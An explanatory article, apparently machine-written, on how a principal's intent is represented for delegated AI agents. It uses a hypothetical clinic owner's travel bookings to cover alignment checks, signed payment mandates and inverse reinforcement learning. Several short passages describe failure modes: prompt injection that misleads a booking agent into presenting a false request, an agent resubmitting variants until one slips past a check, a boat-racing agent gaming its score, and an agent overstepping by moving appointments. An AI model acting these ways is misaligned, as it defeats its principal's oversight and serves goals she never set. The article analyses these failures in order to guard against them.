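# Digital representations of a principal's intent: how they are built, consulted for alignment checks and course corrections, and how they fail

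## What a digital representation of intent is and how it is used

A digital representation of intent is a machine-readable model of what a person or organisation wants an AI system to achieve on their behalf. It can be a page of written rules, a set of numbers that software has estimated from past choices, or a language model trained to answer as a particular person would. People build such models mostly so that software can compare them with the actions an AI system plans or has already taken. A mismatch is a reason to stop, ask or change course.

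Dana, a hypothetical user, runs a small clinic and travels two or three times a month to conferences, suppliers and a partner practice in another city. She has handed her travel bookings to an AI system with access to her calendar, email and the clinic's payment card. Each trip involves dozens of small choices about times, fares, hotels and cancellation terms, and Dana can't review them all because she sees patients all day.

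Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, define delegation as giving another party the task of fulfilling one's goals. Following economists, they call the party that delegates the principal and the party that takes on the task the agent. Dana is the principal and the booking software is the agent. Korinek and Balwit count anything as an agent if it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, so the word does not imply that the software has a mind. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) defines an agent more mechanically, as something that acts on its environment according to an objective that may come from the developer, the user or both. Commercial agents therefore often have several principals. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counts itself, the businesses that build on its models and the end users as principals. Dana's case has only one principal, which is enough to produce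 most of the difficulties.

Korinek and Balwit stress that delegation is only useful if the agent has some discretion. If Dana had to approve every fare, she might as well book the flights herself. But that discretion also allows the agent to go wrong. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) describes a principal, an agent, a scope of authorised tasks, and a corrector who reviews only some of the agent's outputs. Dana is both principal and corrector, and she reviews perhaps one booking in ten.

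A principal's intent is what she aims to achieve by delegating, together with the limits she would set. It is narrower than her values as a whole. An intent representation is any machine-readable model of that intent, however it was made.

### Why the instruction is not enough

Dana's instructions are not enough for this job, partly because they are incomplete. A person who asks for a flight does not also tell the agent not to cancel the afternoon's patients to make room for it. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to clean up a desktop and loses all the files on it. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details itself while keeping side effects under control, rather than relying on users to write longer instructions. The agent therefore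 needs some basis for the details it fills in.

Instructions are also ambiguous. Korinek and Balwit imagine a man who tells his phone at 11 p.m. to "call Jon". He means his brother, who is listed in his contacts as "Jonathan", but the phone calls and wakes his boss. They expected AI systems to be poor at using common sense to resolve such cases. Language models have become much better at this since 2022, but the right answer still depends on facts that the instruction leaves out, such as who Jon is to the speaker and what the speaker is about to do.

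Instructions also become outdated. In January, Dana tells the agent to avoid flights before nine because she takes her daughter to school. By September her daughter goes alone, but the agent still follows the rule, which costs Dana money without her noticing.

Korinek and Balwit say intent can be lost when the principal works out her goals, when she conveys them to the agent, and when the agent turns them into actions. An error at any of these points can affect the final booking. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds that the principal cannot directly observe what the agent has taken in, so any difference from what she meant can persist through everything it does later. This is a reason to keep a model of Dana's intent outside the agent, where she or other software can consult it.

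### Which of Dana's wishes to represent

"What Dana wants" can mean several things, and *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six that an AI system could serve. A single flight booking can show how they differ. On Monday Dana writes, "Book the cheapest flight to Hamburg on Wednesday." She has patients from nine to five on Wednesday and a meeting in Hamburg at nine on Thursday.

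| Target | What the agent goes by | What it books |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | What Dana tells it to do | The 06:30 for €49, the cheapest that day, which leaves a full waiting room behind |
| Expressed intention | What she means it to do | The cheapest flight after her last patient, the 21:50 for €70 |
| Revealed preference | What her behaviour shows she prefers | The 19:00 for €140, on the airline she has nearly always used |
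| Informed preference | What she would want if she were rational and informed | The 18:45 for €90 from a smaller airport she has never looked up, which gets her to the hotel sooner |
| Interest | What is best for her, objectively speaking | A mid-afternoon flight, with her last appointments moved, because she has slept badly for weeks |
| Value | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that | The evening train, if short flights are wrong where a train will do |

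Gabriel raises objections to every row. An agent that obeys instructions literally can repeat the mistake of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Expressed intentions are much better, but an agent may need to understand much of the speaker's culture to grasp them, and an intention can itself be misinformed or harmful. Behaviour is easy to observe, but many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and it carries little information about emergencies and other rare situations. People also choose things that hurt them, or lower their hopes to fit poor circumstances. Dana may keep choosing one airline only because a website lists it first.

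The last three rows are further from anything Dana has said or done. To work out her informed preferences, someone has to correct the preferences she shows, and a well-informed person can still want something harmful. Her interests leave out other people's claims. Values can include those claims, but someone must decide whose values count. Gabriel favours principles that combine several of the six, and thinks the hard part is finding ones that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

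Intent, in the sense used for delegation, is closest to the second row. Dana delegated her bookings, not her sleep or her conscience. If the agent moved her patients so that she could rest, it would have overstepped even if it was right about her health. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic draws a similar line for Claude. The model should act on its best guess about what its principals currently want rather than on conclusions they have not yet reached, and check in with them if it is uncertain.

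The second row still depends partly on Dana's values, because the agent can rule out the 06:30 only if it knows that she cares about her patients, which is not in the instruction. Gabriel makes the point more generally that to respond to an intention, a system may have to understand things that are independent of it. An agent that follows only intent will also serve a bad intent as readily as a good one. Korinek and Balwit call the fit with the operator's goals direct alignment and the fit with society's goals social alignment, so a perfect model of Dana would secure only direct alignment.

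### How an intention differs from a desire

Dana can rationally want to be both in Hamburg and at the clinic on Thursday morning, but something has gone wrong if she *intends* both while knowing that she can't be in two places. The philosopher Michael Bratman draws this distinction in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), with the example of a man who would like both to play basketball today and to finish a paper. Bratman explains it by treating intentions, unlike desires, as parts of plans. People make plans to coordinate their activities over time and with each other, and a plan is little use for that unless all its parts could be carried out together if the planner's beliefs were true.

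Bratman also observes that people sometimes settle on one of several options that they find equally attractive. A model of someone's intent therefore has to store their decisions as well as their preferences. Suppose two flights suit Dana equally well, she picks the earlier one, and she asks a colleague to meet her when it lands. A model that stores only how much she likes each flight gives both the same score, so a swap to the later flight looks harmless even though it would leave her colleague waiting at the airport.

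In Bratman's (1987) theory, plans are partial, and the planner fills in details as the time approaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains that on this view even a person's strongest desire does not amount to an intention, because it need not involve a commitment to act, whereas an intention resists reconsideration and leads the person to reason about means. Other philosophers disagree. Some reduce intentions to desires plus beliefs about means, some treat an intention as a kind of belief about what one is going to do, and a few call the special demand for consistency a myth. The designer of a booking agent can probably ignore this dispute, because Dana settles things in advance and other people rely on what she has settled, whatever intentions turn out to be.

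### Reward functions, policies and competing hypotheses

Software often represents a person's wishes as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. A crude one for Dana might start every flight at 100 points, then subtract one point for every €2 of the fare and 20 for every hour of clinic time missed. The 21:50 to Hamburg then scores 65. The 06:30 is cheaper, but it would make her miss eight hours of clinic time, so it scores minus 84.5.

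A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as "after a clinic day, take the 19:00 flight". Software can learn a policy by copying Dana's past bookings without representing why she made them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) borrows a distinction from political theory and compares software that imitates past choices to a delegate, who does what the voters say. It compares software that maximises a learned reward, meant to capture the person's real welfare, to a trustee, who uses judgement about what is good for the voters. Copying serves Dana well while her circumstances stay the same. A reward function can in principle also rank flights on a route she has never flown, if it correctly represents what she cares about. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for estimating a reward function from observed behaviour.

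The agent will rarely be sure which reward function is Dana's, so it can keep several hypotheses and assign a probability to each. After twenty bookings it might give 60 per cent to "she mostly wants low fares", 30 per cent to "she mostly wants to protect clinic hours" and 10 per cent to "she is collecting airline points". When Dana turns down the 06:30, probability shifts from the first hypothesis to the second. The probabilities help the agent decide what to ask Dana about, such as a booking that looks excellent under one likely hypothesis and terrible under another. However, the agent can only consider intentions in its hypothesis space, which is the set of possible intentions the representation can express. If none of them concerns sleep, no amount of evidence will lead the agent to conclude that Dana is tired.

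### One pass through the loop

Dana's agent is now arranging a two-day visit to a supplier, with the return on a Friday. Checking its work against her intent takes five steps.

1. Software builds the representation, from what Dana has written, from her past bookings, or from both. Suppose that it contains a budget of €400 per trip, a rule that she must be at the clinic when it opens at eight, and a ban on moving appointments.
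2. An alignment check compares the agent's plan with the representation. The plan includes a return flight that lands at 07:10 on Friday, and the airport is an hour from the clinic.
3. The software raises a concern. It holds the payment, tells Dana what the conflict is and proposes a course correction, in this case a flight home on Thursday evening for €60 more.
4. Dana decides. She replies that a colleague opens the clinic this Friday, so the morning flight is fine.
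5. The software updates the representation. It now has to settle whether the colleague opens every Friday or only this one, and Dana's reply supports either reading.

The proposed correction was wrong but did no harm, because the decision was Dana's. The check was still worth making, since the plan conflicted with the best information the software had.

Some systems can carry out the fourth step without asking a person. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes a mechanism that compares an agent's inputs, including earlier messages and tool outputs, with an "Intent Profile" of the agent's purpose and constraints. The mechanism may interpret an unclear request, remove instructions that come from untrusted content, limit the tools or data the agent can use, or block the request if no version of it fits the profile. This is faster than asking a person, but a profile of an agent's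 job contains much less than a model of Dana would, and the software probably could not have learned from it who opens the clinic on Friday.

### Goal or reference

A representation of intent can serve as a goal or as a reference. The agent can treat it as a goal and choose the option that scores highest against it. Alternatively, the agent can choose by some other means, such as following the pattern of Dana's past trips, and software then checks the choice against the representation and either approves it or flags it.

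Both uses appear in an early design for software agents, described in Bratman, Israel and Pollack's *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988). One component looks for ways to carry out the agent's existing plans, and a filter discards new options that are incompatible with them. The filter is recognisably a forerunner of the alignment check, but the plans are the agent's own, so applying the design to another person's intent extends it.

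Flaws in a representation matter much more when an agent uses it as a goal than when it uses it as a reference. Suppose a search returns 400 itineraries, and the six cheapest involve a night on an airport bench. Dana's representation covers price and arrival time but not where she spends the night. An agent that maximises the score will pick one of the six whenever they arrive in time. An agent that books the way Dana used to will hardly ever propose one, so the same omission in its reference will seldom matter. Gabriel makes the general point that the outcome that scores best on an almost correct stand-in objective can still be disastrous by the standard of what the person really wanted. He cites an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which circled endlessly for points and never finished the race.

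A representation used as a reference can also hold less than one used as a goal. A goal has to rank every itinerary against every other, which includes setting how much money an hour of Dana's sleep is worth. A reference only has to classify the current booking as "fits", "conflicts" or "unclear", and Dana can deal with the unclear ones. Bratman and colleagues accepted an imperfect filter as long as it was quick. It could be "leaky" and let through options it should have stopped, which for Dana would mean a bad booking, or "clogged" and stop options that were fine, which would mean a needless message.

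*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using the theory of delegation. People routinely delegate to those whose values differ from theirs, such as a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay. Being willing to hand over *any* decision is far more demanding, because it requires total trust in the agent's beliefs even when the two share the same values, and near-perfect alignment when they do not. The result applies to idealised agents who maximise expected utility, and it concerns whom to trust rather than how to check them. Still, a representation that serves as the goal for everything an agent does is in much the same position as a delegate trusted with any decision, unlike one used only as a reference for travel bookings.

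The advantage depends on how the agent responds to a refusal. If it keeps submitting variants until one passes, it is in effect searching for gaps in the representation, and the bench at the airport becomes a likely result again.

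## Writing intent down: formal languages, structured specifications and signed mandates

The most direct way to build an intent representation is for the principal to write it down. Dana can read a written record, correct it and show it to a colleague, which she can't easily do with numbers that software has estimated from her bookings. The hard part is choosing a form. Software can reliably check a price limit, but a price limit captures very little of what she means. A phrase such as "nothing too exhausting" captures more, but a person or program has to interpret it. Armed forces, network operators and payment companies have all needed written intent that software can use, and have settled on quite different formats.

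### Stating the end rather than the steps

Military commanders regularly give orders to people they may not be able to reach later, so they add a statement of intent that describes the operation's purpose and the situation it should produce. Suppose an officer orders a platoon to hold a bridge so that a convoy can cross. If the convoy takes another road, the platoon can leave without new orders only if it knows why it was holding the bridge.

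Software that simulates or plans operations needs the same information in a form it can process. *Operations Intent and Effects Model and Formalism* (Gustavsson, Heib and colleagues, 2009) presents a model that links an initial state, people's actions, the effects of those actions and the commander's desired end state. The paper offers the model, along with a grammar for expressing effects and command intent, to two efforts to standardise how military simulations describe scenarios and orders. Such a grammar fixes which words can fill each part of a statement, so that two programs read it the same way.

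Dana's Hamburg trip fits this model. The starting state is that she is at the clinic at five on Wednesday, and the end state is that she is in Hamburg, rested, before nine on Thursday. The 21:50 flight is an action towards that end state. If the airline cancels it, the agent can still work towards the recorded end state, and the evening train may get her there in time. However, Dana can only record what the vocabulary has words for. If its designers provided words for places and times but none for being rested, she has to leave that out, and nobody who reads the record later will see that anything is missing.

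Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025), in *How a machine can understand the command intent*, note that people have to program a commander's intent into planning software by hand, which takes valuable time. They tested a tool that starts from free text. It analyses the commander's language and grammar to find the relevant information, then displays a representation of the intent for the commander to check. The military calls this step a back brief, in which the person who receives an order explains it back to the person who gave it, so that misunderstandings are found before anyone acts. The tool then derives a computable measure of effectiveness from the intent. Planning software could simulate many courses of action and use this measure to score how well each one serves the commander's purpose.

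The researchers proposed a new quantitative metric for how well software understands an intent, and they tested the results qualitatively with platoon commanders of the 11th Airmobile Brigade. The commanders were positively surprised by the level of understanding and appreciated the feedback that let them check it. This supports the back brief more than the measure. A commander can quickly tell whether a summary has the right bridge and the right deadline, but can't as easily tell whether a formula will rank hundreds of simulated plans correctly. If the formula counted the minutes that troops spend within 100 metres of the bridge, a plan in which they stand beside its ruins would score perfectly. Schadd and colleagues call the measure a first step. Planning software would use it as a goal, so an omission could do the same kind of damage as the one that left Dana on an airport bench.

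### Goals that stay in force

Computer networks are an easier case because software can measure much of what their operators care about. *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022; RFC 9315) defines intent as a set of goals and outcomes, without specifying how to achieve them. The document reflects the consensus of an internet research group and is not a standard. The principal is the network's operator, not the people whose traffic it carries.

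In network management, intent differs from policy, which is a set of rules about what to do when certain events occur. "When the load on a link passes a threshold, send an alert" is a policy rule. An instruction to keep a customer's traffic away from one vendor's equipment, even if the service gets worse, is intent, because it specifies the outcome and leaves the software to determine how to achieve it. A service model describes a particular service that a customer receives, but does not define an outcome for software to maintain automatically.

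The distinction matters for alignment checks because software can confirm that it followed a rule without checking whether the rule helped. Rules can also conflict. If Dana has written "always take the cheapest flight" and "never fly before nine", and the cheapest flight leaves at 06:30, the agent must break one rule, and neither specifies which. Clemm and colleagues note that a policy system has no information about the intent behind its rules, so a user or some outside logic has to settle the conflict. A statement of intent can include how to resolve it, as the vendor instruction does by accepting worse service.

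In another of their examples, an operator wants to use as much of the network's capacity as possible, even if data is delayed or lost, unless service has deteriorated by at least 20 per cent from its historical mean. Suppose data on this network has taken an average of 40 milliseconds to arrive.

The software first obtains the intent through a dialogue with the operator, a stage that Clemm and colleagues call ingestion. They expect the first version to be vague or incomplete, and the software refines it with the operator's help. Here it might ask which service levels count and what period to average over. The operator replies that only delay matters and the period is last year, so delay must stay below 48 milliseconds. The software stores the validated version as the "single source of truth", the reference for all later comparisons.

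Next, translation turns the intent into courses of action, such as sending more traffic over links with spare capacity even where the route is longer. Another set of functions then carries out the configuration steps across the network.

From then on, the software monitors the network and compares its measurements with the stored intent. The network complies at first, with a delay of 45 milliseconds, but over the following months routine changes to individual devices raise the delay to 50. Clemm and colleagues call this gradual departure from the intent "intent drift". In the inner loop, the software can move some traffic elsewhere without involving anyone, then verify that the delay has fallen. If traffic has grown so much that no configuration keeps the delay below 48, the software reports to the operator in an outer loop, where the intent itself can change. The operator can accept longer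 delays, pay for more capacity or withdraw the intent.

The operator's answer about the mean matters. If the software had used the past month instead of last year, delay could have risen a little every week and still passed every check, because it would never have been 20 per cent above the recent average.

Clemm and colleagues recommend safeguards against mistakes in the intent statement itself, including an automatic return to an earlier safe state. Such a return suits a router's settings, which software can restore in seconds, but it would help Dana much less because it can't undo a morning of missed appointments.

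### What a signature adds

When an agent spends money, the principal's intent matters to other people too. An airline that receives an order from software can't tell from the order alone whether Dana approved it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), introduced in 2025, addresses this with mandates, which are digitally signed structured records. Dana's phone signs a mandate by computing a code from the record and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key made the signature and that nobody has altered the record since.

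The first version of AP2 includes an Intent Mandate for purchases that an agent makes while the user is away. Suppose Dana wants a flight home from Hamburg on Thursday and asks the agent to buy one when the price falls. The mandate may contain the following fields.

| Field | What it holds | For Dana's flight |
|---|---|---|
| Payer and payee | Verifiable identities of the user, the merchant and their credential providers | Dana, the airline and the firms that handle their payment details |
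| Payment methods | The methods that the user has authorised | The clinic's card |
| Risk payload | Signals that merchants, payment processors and card issuers need to assess risk | How Dana logged in, for example |
| Shopping intent | Product categories or specific items, with criteria such as refundability | A refundable ticket for Thursday after 17:00, up to €150 |
| Prompt playback | The agent's understanding of the request, in ordinary language | "Buy the first refundable flight home on Thursday evening that costs €150 or less" |
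| Time to live | When the mandate expires | Wednesday at midnight |

Prompt playback is essentially a signed back brief. If Dana meant a flight that *lands* on Thursday evening, this is her chance to notice the mistake.

A signed request can still be unclear. In an example from AP2, a user wants two concert tickets for at most $1,000, as close to the main stage as possible. The merchant has three kinds of seats that qualify, and can either require the user to come back and choose or sell the cheapest. AP2 leaves this decision to merchants, who may weigh lost sales against returns and unhappy customers. The merchant therefore decides whether the user's intent is clear enough, despite having an interest in the sale.

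AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* replaces the Intent Mandate with a Checkout Mandate for what the agent buys and a Payment Mandate for how it pays. Each can be open, setting limits in advance, or closed, covering a specific purchase. If Dana will be away, she signs the two open mandates, and her agent later signs the closed ones with its own key. The merchant checks the purchase against the limits in the open Checkout Mandate, and the company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment. AP2 requires these checks to be done by deterministic code rather than a language model.

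This requirement restricts what the mandates can express. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight kinds of limit. They cover the amount of a payment, the total budget, how often the agent may reuse the mandate, the payment date, the permitted payees, payment instruments and payment-initiation services, and a link to a particular Checkout Mandate. The *Checkout Mandate* defines only two: a list of permitted merchants and a list of acceptable items with their quantities. Software matches the items by ID, so a customer who would take either red or blue shoes has to approve a list with both products on it.

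This is awkward for flights. Dana could approve the ID of every Thursday-evening ticket she would accept, but neither list of limits has an entry for "lands before eleven". Developers can add new kinds of limit if they define how software should evaluate them. A landing time would be easy to evaluate, but "not too exhausting" would need a formula, which could go wrong in the same way as the one for the bridge.

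Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification, describes a chain of up to three signed records. In the first, which lasts about a year, a credential provider, such as the bank that issued a card, vouches for the user's identity. The second contains the user's limits and identifies the key of the agent that may act on them. It lasts between a day and 30 days if the agent will work alone. The agent signs the third, which gives the details of the final purchase and lasts about five minutes. If the user confirms the final purchase personally, the first two records are enough. Each party sees only the parts relevant to its role.

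Mastercard distinguishes limits that software can enforce, such as the amount and the merchant, from descriptive fields such as brand, colour and size, which only provide context. Fourez (2026) introduces the specification on Mastercard's behalf in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* and mentions people asking an agent to buy "a specific item in the right size". But size is a descriptive field, so an item in the wrong size could pass the check unless a list of allowed items rules it out.

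If all the checks succeed, the signatures are good evidence that the holder of Dana's key approved these limits for this agent and that nobody has altered them. The checks also show that the purchase stays within the limits that software can test. In a dispute over an agent that paid €220 when the limit was €150, anyone can see the discrepancy by comparing the mandate with the ticket. The evidence is weaker when Dana has not signed personally, because AP2 also lets merchants accept signatures from agent providers they trust, and such a signature shows only that the provider vouches for her approval.

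Even Dana's own signature doesn't prove that the limits match what she wanted, because her agent drafts them and the protocol doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that it is infeasible to prevent prompt injection, in which text from a website or email feeds new instructions to an agent, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. A malicious website could mislead Dana's agent into showing her a plausible but false request. AP2 requires a trusted screen, with no language model behind it, to show her the mandate before she signs, but this only helps if she reads it carefully enough to spot the problem.

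A valid signature does not prove that the user got what she wanted, and it can even count against her. In one of AP2's dispute scenarios, an agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the cart anyway. The key evidence is then her signature on the cart containing the wrong shoes. These scenarios are only guidance, since each payment network defines its own liability rules.

### Asking about what the record omits

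All these formats depend on people mentioning what matters to them, but people leave out things that seem too obvious to mention or that concern situations they have never faced. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tried to fill such gaps by having GPT-4, then a leading language model, interview people about what they wanted. The model asked open-ended or yes-or-no questions, or made up borderline cases for people to judge. The interviews covered which articles to recommend, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a valid email address.

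The researchers then tested how well the model could predict each person's judgements on new cases. The interviews were often more informative than instructions people had written themselves or examples they had labelled. Participants also reported that the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they had not anticipated. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence about current systems, but asking is still useful because people don't anticipate every relevant consideration on their own.

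Dana would probably reveal more in response to borderline cases than to a general question. If the agent asks what she cares about in a flight, she mentions price and times. If it offers to save her €60 with a flight that lands at one in the morning before a full clinic day, she refuses, and the agent can add an entry about sleep. But somebody has to think of the case first, and an agent that never brings up noisy hotels may never find out that she can't sleep in them. She might also choose differently on a real trip than on an imaginary one.

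Questions can wait until real options are available. In the first version of AP2, a merchant who is unsure what the user needs can ask for more information, and the answers can go into an updated Intent Mandate. Dana would then be answering questions about actual seats at actual prices, but the agent would have to interrupt her, possibly while she is with a patient. Some developers hope to reduce such interruptions with a digital twin, a model meant to answer as a particular person would, although the twin can be wrong about her.

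### Dana's intent as a written record

Dana borrows from all of these formats in her record below. She gives a purpose and an end state, as a military commander would, and a trade-off, as in the networking examples. She also sets firm limits and dates, as in a mandate.

| Entry | What the record contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Dana attends conferences and visits suppliers and the partner practice without neglecting her patients | What counts as neglect |
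| End state | She arrives before her first meeting and is back before her next clinic day | How long before, and how rested she should be |
| Firm limits | At most €400 per trip; no moved appointments; at the clinic by eight on working days | Whether the €400 includes the hotel, and whether a colleague may open the clinic instead |
| Trade-off | A higher fare is acceptable if it protects clinic hours | How much higher |
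| Temporary rule | No flights before nine, because she takes her daughter to school; review on 1 September | What to do if the school run ends sooner |
| Authority | The agent may buy refundable tickets with the clinic's card | Whether it may buy a non-refundable ticket that is much cheaper |
| Doubtful cases | Ask Dana | How long to wait for her answer while the fare is rising |

Once Dana has settled what the €400 covers, software can easily test the price, the arrival time and the review date. It can't test the purpose in the same way, but the purpose helps in cases where the firm limits work badly. The flight that lands at 07:10 on a Friday breaks the eight o'clock rule, but if a colleague opens the clinic, Dana can take it without neglecting anyone. A person or a language model that reads the purpose therefore has grounds to ask her about the flight instead of rejecting it.

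Dana's original instruction to avoid early flights remained in place after the school run ended. The temporary rule is less likely to remain after it is no longer needed, because the agent can use its reason and review date to determine when to bring it up again and what to ask about.

The right-hand column lists only the gaps that somebody has noticed. The record omits where Dana spends the night and which airline she has nearly always chosen. She never thought to write either down, but her past bookings contain evidence of both.

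## Inferring intent from behaviour: how inverse reinforcement learning works

Dana's booking history shows several years of fares she paid, airlines she chose and hotels she never went back to. Software can learn her wishes from it only by assuming something about how her choices depend on what she wants. If she had booked at random, the history would contain no information about her wishes. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that her choices were good by her own standards, or at least that she chose better options more often than worse ones.

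Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. For Dana, a state might include her location, the time and her remaining budget, and an action might be boarding a train or waiting for the next one. The software also receives a record of what she did in each state. It outputs either a single reward function or a probability distribution over many.

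In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a person's behaviour optimal. Suppose Dana starts each working day either rested or tired. Taking the train gives her a 90 per cent chance of being rested the next day, and taking the bus gives her a 50 per cent chance. A rested day is worth *r* to her and a tired day is worth *t*. If she always takes the train and her choices are optimal, *r* must be at least as large as *t*.

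The general condition follows the same reasoning. Ng and Russell label the actions so that the person's choice in each state is called action 1. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities for that action, Pₐ the table for some alternative *a*, and R the list of rewards for the states. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The value V of each state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, so V = R + γP₁V. Solving for V gives (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The person's behaviour is optimal if no alternative leads to better states on average, which means that for every alternative and every state:

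(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

In Dana's case, the condition reduces to 0.4(*r* − *t*) ≥ 0, because the train raises her chance of a rested day by 0.4. This holds if *r* is 10 and *t* is 0, but also if both are 0, which would mean she has no preference. Ng and Russell therefore add a preference for rewards under which the person's action beats the next best one by a wide margin. Doubling every reward also doubles the margin, so they also need to limit how large the rewards can be. Even then, the data may not single out the true reward function, a problem known as identifiability.

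Assuming strict optimality also rules out mistakes. If Dana takes the bus even once, the software has to find rewards that make both the train and the bus optimal. This is only possible if *r* equals *t*, so the software would infer from a single bus journey that she doesn't care whether she is rested.

### Allowing for mistakes

Later methods assume that people usually, but not always, choose what they want most. In the standard version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × utility), where β is called the rationality parameter. When β is zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option.

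On a conference trip, Dana can take a train, which costs $200 and takes three hours, or a bus, which costs $100 and takes five. Her agent initially assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that an hour of her time is worth $20 to her and that it is worth $80.

| | If an hour is worth $20 | If an hour is worth $80 |
|---|---|---|
| Train, fare plus time | $260 | $440 |
| Bus, fare plus time | $200 | $500 |
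| Chance that she takes the train, if β is 0.05 per dollar | 5% | 95% |
| Chance that she takes the train, if β is 0.01 per dollar | 35% | 65% |

When Dana takes the train, the software uses Bayes' rule to multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of this choice under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. If β is 0.05, the probability that an hour is worth $80 to her rises from 0.5 to about 0.95. If β is 0.01, it rises only to about 0.65, because someone that erratic often takes the train even when the bus would suit her better. At the lower β, Dana would have to take the train five times to provide as much evidence as one journey does at the higher β.

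Suppose a direct flight home would save Dana two hours and cost $140 more, or $70 for each hour saved. With β at 0.05, the agent's average estimate of what an hour is worth to her is $77, so it buys the direct flight. With β at 0.01, the average is $59, so it doesn't. An agent that overestimates how reliably Dana chooses could therefore spend her money based on too little evidence, in this case one train ticket.

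Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL (2007) extends this calculation to sequences of actions, where an early choice can matter mainly because of what it makes possible later.

1. It assigns a prior probability to each candidate reward function R.
2. For each candidate, it computes Q(s, a; R), the total reward that Dana could expect if she took action *a* in state *s* and acted well from then on.
3. It computes the probability of each action she actually took, which is proportional to exp(β × Q).
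4. It multiplies these probabilities together and by the prior, then rescales across all the candidates.

As a formula, with one factor for each action that Dana took:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × ∏ [exp(βQ(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′; R))]

The sum runs over every action *a′* she could have taken in the same state. The second step takes a lot of computation because the software has to solve a planning problem for every candidate. There are usually too many candidates to list, so the software has to work with a sample.

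Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, applies the exponential rule to whole journeys instead of single actions. It describes a journey ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), such as its hours and dollars, and gives each feature a weight *w*:

P(ξ | w) = exp(w · φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

Here Z(w) is the sum of the exponentials over all possible journeys, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The software then adjusts the weights until the predicted journeys have the same average features as the real ones. Of all the distributions that match those averages, this one has the highest entropy, so it assumes as little as possible about which journeys Dana takes.

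Suppose Dana faces the same choice between train and bus ten times and takes the train eight times, so her journeys average 3.4 hours. For simplicity, the software fixes the weight on money at −0.05 per dollar and fits only the weight on time. It first values her time at $20 an hour. The model then predicts that she will nearly always take the bus and average 4.9 hours, which is too long. At $80 an hour, it predicts 3.1 hours, which is too short. At about $64, it predicts 3.4 hours, matching her actual average, so the software keeps that value.

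*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes both methods as modelling the person as a "noisily expert" demonstrator. Bayesian IRL has an explicit prior over rewards, while the maximum-entropy method has an implicit one, because it initially treats all journeys as equally likely. In both methods, the software passively observes a person who acts as if it weren't there.

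### When the person knows that software is learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify two problems with using plain IRL to build an assistant. The first is that the assistant shouldn't adopt the person's reward function as its own. A robot that watches people in the morning will learn that they want coffee, but it shouldn't want coffee itself. Having the robot maximise reward for the person easily fixes this. The second problem, which is harder to fix, is that efficient behaviour is often a poor way to teach. Someone who makes coffee as quickly as possible never shows the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot is left on the hotplate.

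Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose an alternative, cooperative IRL, which is a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows, and the robot starts with a prior over θ. Both act, and each observes what the other does. Nobody has to program the robot to learn or tell the person to teach, because both activities increase the shared reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its probabilities for θ.

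"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" illustrates the incentive to teach with a workshop that makes paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The person goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the person very slightly prefers staples.

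If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expected her to act this way would conclude that θ was below 0.5, use the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore gives up 0.02 on her own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's. When both play optimally, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

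Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of reward parameters. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid for the first half, and the robot then continued alone, using maximum-entropy IRL to infer the reward from her steering. A person who only maximised her own reward went to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. One who also tried to be informative visited other valuable areas. The researchers measured regret, the reward that the robot lost because it didn't know the true reward function. When the reward depended on three features, regret was 11.3 with the first kind of person and 0.2 with the second. With ten features, it was 16.1 with the first and 4.3 with the second.

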